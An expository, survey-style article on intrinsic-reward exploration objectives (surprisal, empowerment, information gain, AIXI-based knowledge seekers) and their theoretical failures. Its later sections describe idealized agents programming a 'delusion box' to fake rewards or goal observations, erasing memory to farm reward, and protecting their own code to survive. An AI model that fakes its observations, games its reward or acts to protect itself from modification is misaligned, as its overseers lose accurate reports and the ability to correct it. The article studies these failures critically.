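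A good representation must keep the information that matters for control as well as ignore noise. In random environments, the forward and backward representations together can still miss some of that information. Suppose two states offer the same two reliable actions and a third, unreliable one, which leads to the first action's outcome 20% of the time in one state and 50% in the other. An empowerment agent never uses the third action, because the outcomes of the reliable actions make it easier to infer which action was taken. The decoder therefore never has to tell the two states apart, even though a later task might depend on the difference.

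The guarantee for keeping information is also narrow. The backward representation distinguishes all states that differ in $y$ or $w$ if three conditions hold. Those parts must change deterministically, the agent must be able to reach any two states that differ in them from some common starting point in exactly $n$ steps, and the objective must measure influence over the state after $n$ steps.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested an existing skill-learning method, METRA, in a maze, with a four-legged robot, and in a simulated kitchen seen through images. They added gradually changing noise that the agent couldn't influence. Changes in the real state moved the representation at least roughly 1,000 times as much as changes in the noise. In the maze, a linear function could recover the agent's position from the representation almost perfectly. Agents that later learned tasks from the frozen representation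 did much better than agents that learned from the raw noisy state, a fairly weak baseline. Larger networks still filtered out the noise without any added pressure towards simplicity, so the proof's condition that representations be minimal may matter less in practice.

All this noise was outside the agent's control, as the theorem requires. A remote control that switches the screen to a random channel breaks that assumption. With 16 possible pictures, a decoder that compares the screen before and after can usually infer whether the agent pressed the button, so a single choice between pressing and waiting gives about 0.83 bits of empowerment. The decoder needs the picture to recover this information, so an empowerment objective encourages the representation to keep it, as an inverse-dynamics objective does.

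Keller and colleagues found that competence objectives performed weakly when learning from images, while Bastankhah and colleagues found that such an objective produced useful representations in an image-based kitchen. The stop-gradients in Keller's system explain at least part of the difference. They prevented every competence objective from training the latent states, so these objectives could contribute only the data they collected, whereas METRA learns its representation directly from the skill objective. Letting that objective train the latent states might improve them, but it would also let an agent once again raise its reward by changing its representation.

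## What perfect optimizers of these objectives would do

Many of the failures described so far came from imperfect learning. Features drifted, ensembles were too small, and decoders underestimated the agent's influence. Better networks and more data might prevent these failures. To find out which would remain, theorists study agents with unlimited computation that apply Bayes' rule exactly and always find the best plan.

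### Agents that consider every computable environment

The usual starting point is AIXI, an idealized reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI begins with every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives each one a weight, which halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for that environment. Write $w_\nu$ for the weight of environment $\nu$, and $\nu(e)$ for the probability that $\nu$ gives to the next observation $e$. The agent predicts with the weighted mixture

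$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e)$$

and after seeing $e$ it multiplies each weight by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. Environments that predicted the observation well gain weight, and those that ruled it out drop to zero.

AIXI maximizes an external reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) keeps AIXI's mixture but drops the external reward, so the agent only explores. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes three versions of such an agent. The table shows how each would score the four rooms, where $H(w)$ is the entropy of the mixture weights before the observation and $H(w')$ is their entropy afterwards.

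| Agent | Reward | Room A (known buttons) | Room B (unknown wiring), first press | Room C (random television) | Room D (television with remote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | $-\log_2 \xi(e)$ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Square | $-\xi(e)$ | −1 | −½ | −1/16 | −1 |
| KL | $H(w) - H(w')$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Shannon agent maximizes surprisal, and the KL agent maximizes parameter gain without approximation. The Square agent also prefers improbable observations, but its reward cannot exceed 0. If the television in C had 1,000 pictures instead of 16, the Shannon reward would rise from 4 to about 10, while the Square reward would rise only from −0.06 to −0.001. The Shannon and Square agents would choose room C in either case.

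In a deterministic world, where expected surprisal equals information gain, the three agents have much the same objective. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports a theorem for the Shannon and KL agents in such worlds that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy approaches that of the best policy available from its current situation. This result does not hold for the Shannon agent in noisy worlds, as the split of expected surprisal into information gain and noise entropy would suggest. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that the KL agent does not count noise as information. The KL agent also learns to predict the results of actions it never takes, whereas AIXI in general learns to predict only the results of its own policy.

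That last result depends on assumptions about the prior weights and the planning horizon, and on an optimal policy existing. Each gain is a drop in the entropy of the weights, so the gains add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, and their expected total can't exceed the prior's entropy, $H(w)$. If $H(w)$ is finite, the expected gain still available shrinks towards zero. The environments that keep substantial weight then predict nearly the same results for every remaining plan. AIXI's own weights have infinite entropy, so the argument works only with weights that fall off faster or with a discount on later gains.

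Agreement about every remaining plan is weaker than knowing the truth. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which nobody can refute before then. The theorem also covers only plans the agent can still carry out. If an early action destroyed a chance to learn something, the theorem can hold even if the agent never learns it.

These agents are standards of comparison rather than algorithms. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate a nearly optimal knowledge seeker by revising its answer until the answer stops changing, but in general nobody can tell which revision is the last.

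### Hooked on noise

Aslanides built small, approximate versions of the three agents that run in a web browser. The agents explored a 10 × 10 maze, planning six steps ahead and simulating about 600 futures per move. In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", a tile next to the starting position produced observations drawn at random from a large set. The Shannon and Square agents stayed there, while the KL agent explored the maze normally. Aslanides chose a set of observations large enough to trap the first two agents, so the demonstration illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

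A second experiment, without the noisy tile, had a more surprising result. The maze contained one dispenser, which gave a reward on 75% of visits. In one condition, the agents knew everything except where the dispenser was. In the other, they held separate beliefs about each tile. The table gives the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent visited in 200 steps, with the standard deviation over 50 runs.

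| Agent | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Separate beliefs about every tile |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

In the first condition, the KL agent had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser. It had fully optimized its objective, so every action had a value of exactly zero, and it wandered at random because of how the program broke ties. Whether it went on to explore the rest of the maze depended on which hypotheses it had started with.

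### An alarm that may never ring

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, built an environment in which a single irrevocable choice separates learning from entertainment. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent chooses one of two permanent modes:

- Inspection tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, and then leaves the machine's display dark.
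- Play keeps the display active but doesn't give the answer. The display shows a digit, which the agent controls with its buttons, and a random colour. The agent already knows this rule.

After startup, the agent alternates between observing the display and observing the alarm. It hears the alarm in both modes, so it loses only the early answer by playing.

To judge which choice explores better, Viteri and colleagues ask whether the history collected by one policy can substitute for the history another policy would have collected. A decoder receives the first history and tries to generate a second with the right probabilities. It may use random numbers, but nobody tells it which world it is in. The error is

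$$\delta = \min_{\text{decoders}}\ \max_{\text{worlds}}\ d\big(\text{generated histories},\ \text{real histories}\big)$$

where $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. One policy explores at least as well as another if this error goes to zero as it collects more data. The test has a practical meaning. If the error is 0.01, then in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, using the substitute history costs at most 0.01 on average.

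A history from inspection can substitute for one from play, because a decoder can copy the alarm observations and generate the display's digits and colours from the known rule. The reverse is not possible. Suppose an agent in play mode has heard nothing for 1,000 steps. Its history would be the same whether the alarm was never going to ring or was going to ring at step 5,000. Any decoder must give the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it will be wrong at least half the time. Inspection is therefore strictly better, and the error from skipping it stays at ½ however long the agent waits, because the alarm could always ring later.

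### Which rewards choose inspection

An agent that maximizes a count bonus plays rather than inspects. The bonus for an observation is 1 divided by the square root of one plus the number of times it has already occurred, and the machine has four observation labels. After inspection, nearly every observation has the same label. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that inspects earns a total bonus of at most about 200, while one that holds down a single play button earns about 340. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy maximizing this bonus skips inspection when the scoring period is at least 64 steps.

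An agent that maximizes surprisal also chooses play, however much it discounts the future. The first observation carries 2 bits in either mode, since the inspection answer also comes with a random colour. After that, a playing agent gets 1 bit from the colour every time it looks at the display, while an inspecting agent can expect only 1 more bit over its lifetime, from the timing of the alarm.

The random colour adds nothing to empowerment, but the digit adds 1 bit at each display step because the agent controls it. The agent avoids inspection because it would give up that control. The problem of controllable but pointless variables therefore remains even when empowerment is computed exactly.

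Maximizing information gain leads to the right choice under any discount and over any fixed number of steps. Viteri and colleagues give "never" a prior probability of ½ and make each later delay half as likely as the one before. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and inspection immediately removes 1 bit.

The trouble comes when the agent adds up its gains forever without discounting. A playing agent that has heard $k$ silent alarm steps gives a later alarm a probability of

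$$\frac{1}{2^k+1}$$

which is already less than 0.1% after ten steps. Its uncertainty fades to nothing, so it too collects all 2 bits in the end. Every policy gets the same total, and an agent that maximizes the total has no reason to inspect. An agent with any discount, however slight, inspects.

Averaged over its own prior, an agent that listens for long enough instead of inspecting is almost never wrong, so this tie does little harm if the prior can be trusted and the agent can wait. Viteri and colleagues also define a version of their test that averages over the prior, and information gain passes it in this example. Information gain fails only if the evidence has to be reliable in every possible world, including worlds the agent considers very unlikely. That standard is reasonable if the prior was chosen for convenience, or if a late alarm is the one that matters.

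The two standards agree when there are finitely many possible worlds. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain then rewards every strict improvement in exploration, provided that each world has a positive prior probability. The proof uses the fact that a small average error limits the error in every world. If there are 1,000 equally likely worlds and the average error is 0.0001, the error in any one world is at most 0.1. With infinitely many worlds, there is no smallest prior probability, so the average error doesn't give a single bound for all of them.

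### Learning in instalments

An agent could also be rewarded for how far its beliefs move, which can differ from information gain. Suppose the unknown consists of four fair bits. One action reveals all four at once, while another reveals three of them one after the other and loses the fourth for good. The totals below follow from the definitions Viteri and colleagues use, where $q$ is the agent's probabilities before an update and $p$ is its probabilities after it.

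| Reward for each update | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Squared change, $\sum (p-q)^2$ | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change, $\sum \lvert p-q\rvert$ | 1.88 | 3.00 |
| Hellinger change, $\sum (\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$ | 1.50 | 1.76 |

An agent rewarded for absolute or Hellinger change in its beliefs prefers to learn less, because three small changes add up to more than one large one. Information gain and squared change avoid this because their expected totals depend only on where the agent's beliefs start and end.

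Compression progress, Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its experience, has a different weakness. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, one of two buttons reveals a hidden fact about the world as a 0 or a 1, and the other produces a random 0 or 1. Every later observation repeats that digit, so both buttons produce the same kind of record. If the designer fixes the compressor before deciding which button is informative, then for at least one of the two arrangements, at least one optimal policy presses the random button. The proof covers even a perfect compressor with unlimited computation, but not one that is given information about the possible worlds.

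Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that adds up the substitution errors over a suitable list of possible experiments. It rewards every strict improvement, even with infinitely many worlds, but no algorithm can compute it in general. They tried simplified versions in 22 small sets of worlds, where agents planned three steps and the test used four-step experiments. One version gave a lower error than the squared-change reward in 18 sets, the same error in two and a higher error in two. An earlier test had produced no wins, so the practical case for replacing information gain is weak. The theorems give better support for using information gain with a discount.

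### Changing beliefs without changing the world

Even when information gain works exactly as intended, it ranks an agent's observations by how much they change its beliefs, whereas a goal such as "no fires in the warehouse" ranks states of the world. Suppose an agent thinks a warehouse is equally likely to be on fire or not. Looking inside gives it 1 bit of information whether or not there is a fire. Putting out a fire gives it nothing more, unless it learns something in the process, such as how a fire extinguisher works.

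A goal of this kind invites a shortcut, which is to produce the observations directly. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), model this with a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent can give the box a program, which replaces the real observation with any other. They compare four idealized agents:

- A reinforcement learner programs the box to report the maximum reward. It does so once its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it could earn honestly. With $\bar r = 0.5$, that is 2/3.
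- An agent whose goal is defined by its observations programs the box to show the goal achieved.
- An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly programs the box to produce a simple, repetitive sequence.
- A knowledge seeker mostly leaves the box alone.

The last result depends on what the agent can learn from the box. Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker tries to rule out as many environments as possible. Suppose that environments with a delusion box have a total weight of 1/8, divided equally among 16 possible outside worlds. Once the agent has established that the box exists, watching observations it invents with the box can't reduce the remaining weight below 1/8, while watching the real world can reduce it to 1/128.

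Ring and Orseau assume deterministic environments, and they call most of their reasoning "arguments" instead of proofs. Their agent is related to the Square agent, so it would also be vulnerable to noise in environments with real randomness. It is easy to prove that the KL agent gains no information from an observation that its own program fully determines. Every environment with a working box gives that observation the same probability, so the factor $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$ is 1 for all of them and the weights don't change.

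This protects the agent's sensors but not its memory. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of a fact and can erase that knowledge, returning to even odds. If its reward is the drop in entropy, erasing lowers its total reward by 0.92 bits and relearning restores them, so the agent gains no net reward. If its reward is the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old, erasing adds 2.33 bits and relearning adds another 0.92 on average. The ideal agents avoid this only because they are defined to have perfect memory.

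Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. The reinforcement learner, with its reward guaranteed by the box, behaves like an agent whose only goal is survival. The knowledge seeker also protects its code, because it must stay intelligent to keep learning, but it still has a reason to study the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument supports only the narrower claim that the agent would pursue its stated objective honestly, and doesn't show that this objective is good for anyone else.

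Elon Musk made a related proposal when he introduced the company xAI in 2023. He argued that a maximally curious AI would be safe because it would find humanity more interesting than a world without people. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. Alexander also doubted that developers could reliably give an AI this goal. The formulas support Alexander's reply. Under an information gain objective, people have value only while the agent can still learn from them, and an experiment earns the same reward whether or not it hurts its subject. Musk's argument holds only if leaving people undisturbed continues to give the agent more information than anything else it could do with them or their resources, and no theorem about knowledge seekers implies that.

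### Exploration where mistakes are permanent

Intuitively, an agent that investigates everything will eventually investigate something fatal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a related theorem about reward-seeking agents whose behaviour, in every computable environment, eventually becomes as good as possible from wherever they have ended up. With probability 1, such an agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it never again gets a recognizable chance to destroy itself. For an agent in the real world, this kind of incapacitation would be a severe loss of ability.

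The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely many times. In some computable environment, everything looks the same so far, but one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent must keep trying.
2. The agent therefore tries every course of action infinitely often in situations that keep recurring. This includes any course that has at least some fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying it.
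3. The probability of surviving $n$ such attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is below 1% after 500 attempts.

The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring.

Two of the agents that meet the guarantee, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information gain. BayesExp does so whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero over time. Yet Orseau and colleagues showed that the pure KL agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. These results are compatible because a trap ends the supply of new information, so a knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to stay out while there is more to learn elsewhere. That reason weakens as the agent learns. Suppose an agent has learned everything about its surroundings except what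 lies behind a door that will lock behind it. It goes through, because it would gain some information there and 0 bits by staying outside. If 10 bits remained outside, a patient agent would collect those first.

To avoid a trap, the KL agent also needs a model that predicts the trap, at least as a possibility. Mantiuk's information-seeking agent slipped from the ice into the lava while it was still learning how the ice behaved.

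AIXI doesn't have the guarantee, and it may survive for that reason. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. One always gives a reward of ½. The other either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns "forever" a prior probability of ½ and discounts each step by 10%. At the start, trying the second button once is worth 0.59, against 0.50 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, another try is worth at most 0.46, so it never tries again. It may therefore miss rewards that begin at step 200, but the same caution can keep it from trying something fatal.

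Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that uses information gain to decide when to ask for help. The more Mentee expects to learn from a period of exploration, the more likely it is to hand control to a mentor. The mentor chooses the exploratory actions, so the method is only as safe as the mentor. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help.

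### Curiosity as a temporary means

Researchers who train curious agents can reply that nobody intends curiosity to be the final goal. Plan2Explore's curious policy, for example, only gathers data for a later task policy. The experimenter stops the curious policy after a few million steps, so it hardly matters if it would otherwise have watched a television forever.

The reply is good for most experiments on world models, because they take place in simulators, where the agent can restart after a fatal mistake and the experimenter decides when exploration ends. Exploration then succeeds if the collected data support the later task. An imperfect reward can do well by that measure, as plain prediction error did in Keller's comparison of 24 objectives.

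Switching from exploration to a task reward helps less when an early choice can't be undone. In the alarm environment, an agent that explores for 100 steps with a count bonus skips inspection on the first step. Switching to a task reward at step 101 doesn't recover what inspection would have revealed. If the task is to bet on whether the alarm will ever ring, the agent has to rely on its prior and a period of silence. Switching also can't undo the effects of a robot that breaks an object while exploring, or of a system that acts on people who remember what it did. Stopping exploration early limits the number of such choices but doesn't reverse them.

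The reply also holds only if something ends the exploration. Parameter gain can do this by itself, because an agent with a finite-entropy prior eventually runs out of things to learn. Surprisal in a noisy world and empowerment in a controllable one can stay high forever, so an outside limit has to stop the agent. Agents trained on the sum of a task reward and a curiosity bonus often have no such limit. If the bonus doesn't fade and its weight doesn't shrink, curiosity is a permanent part of the agent's goal, and the results about perfect optimizers apply to that part.
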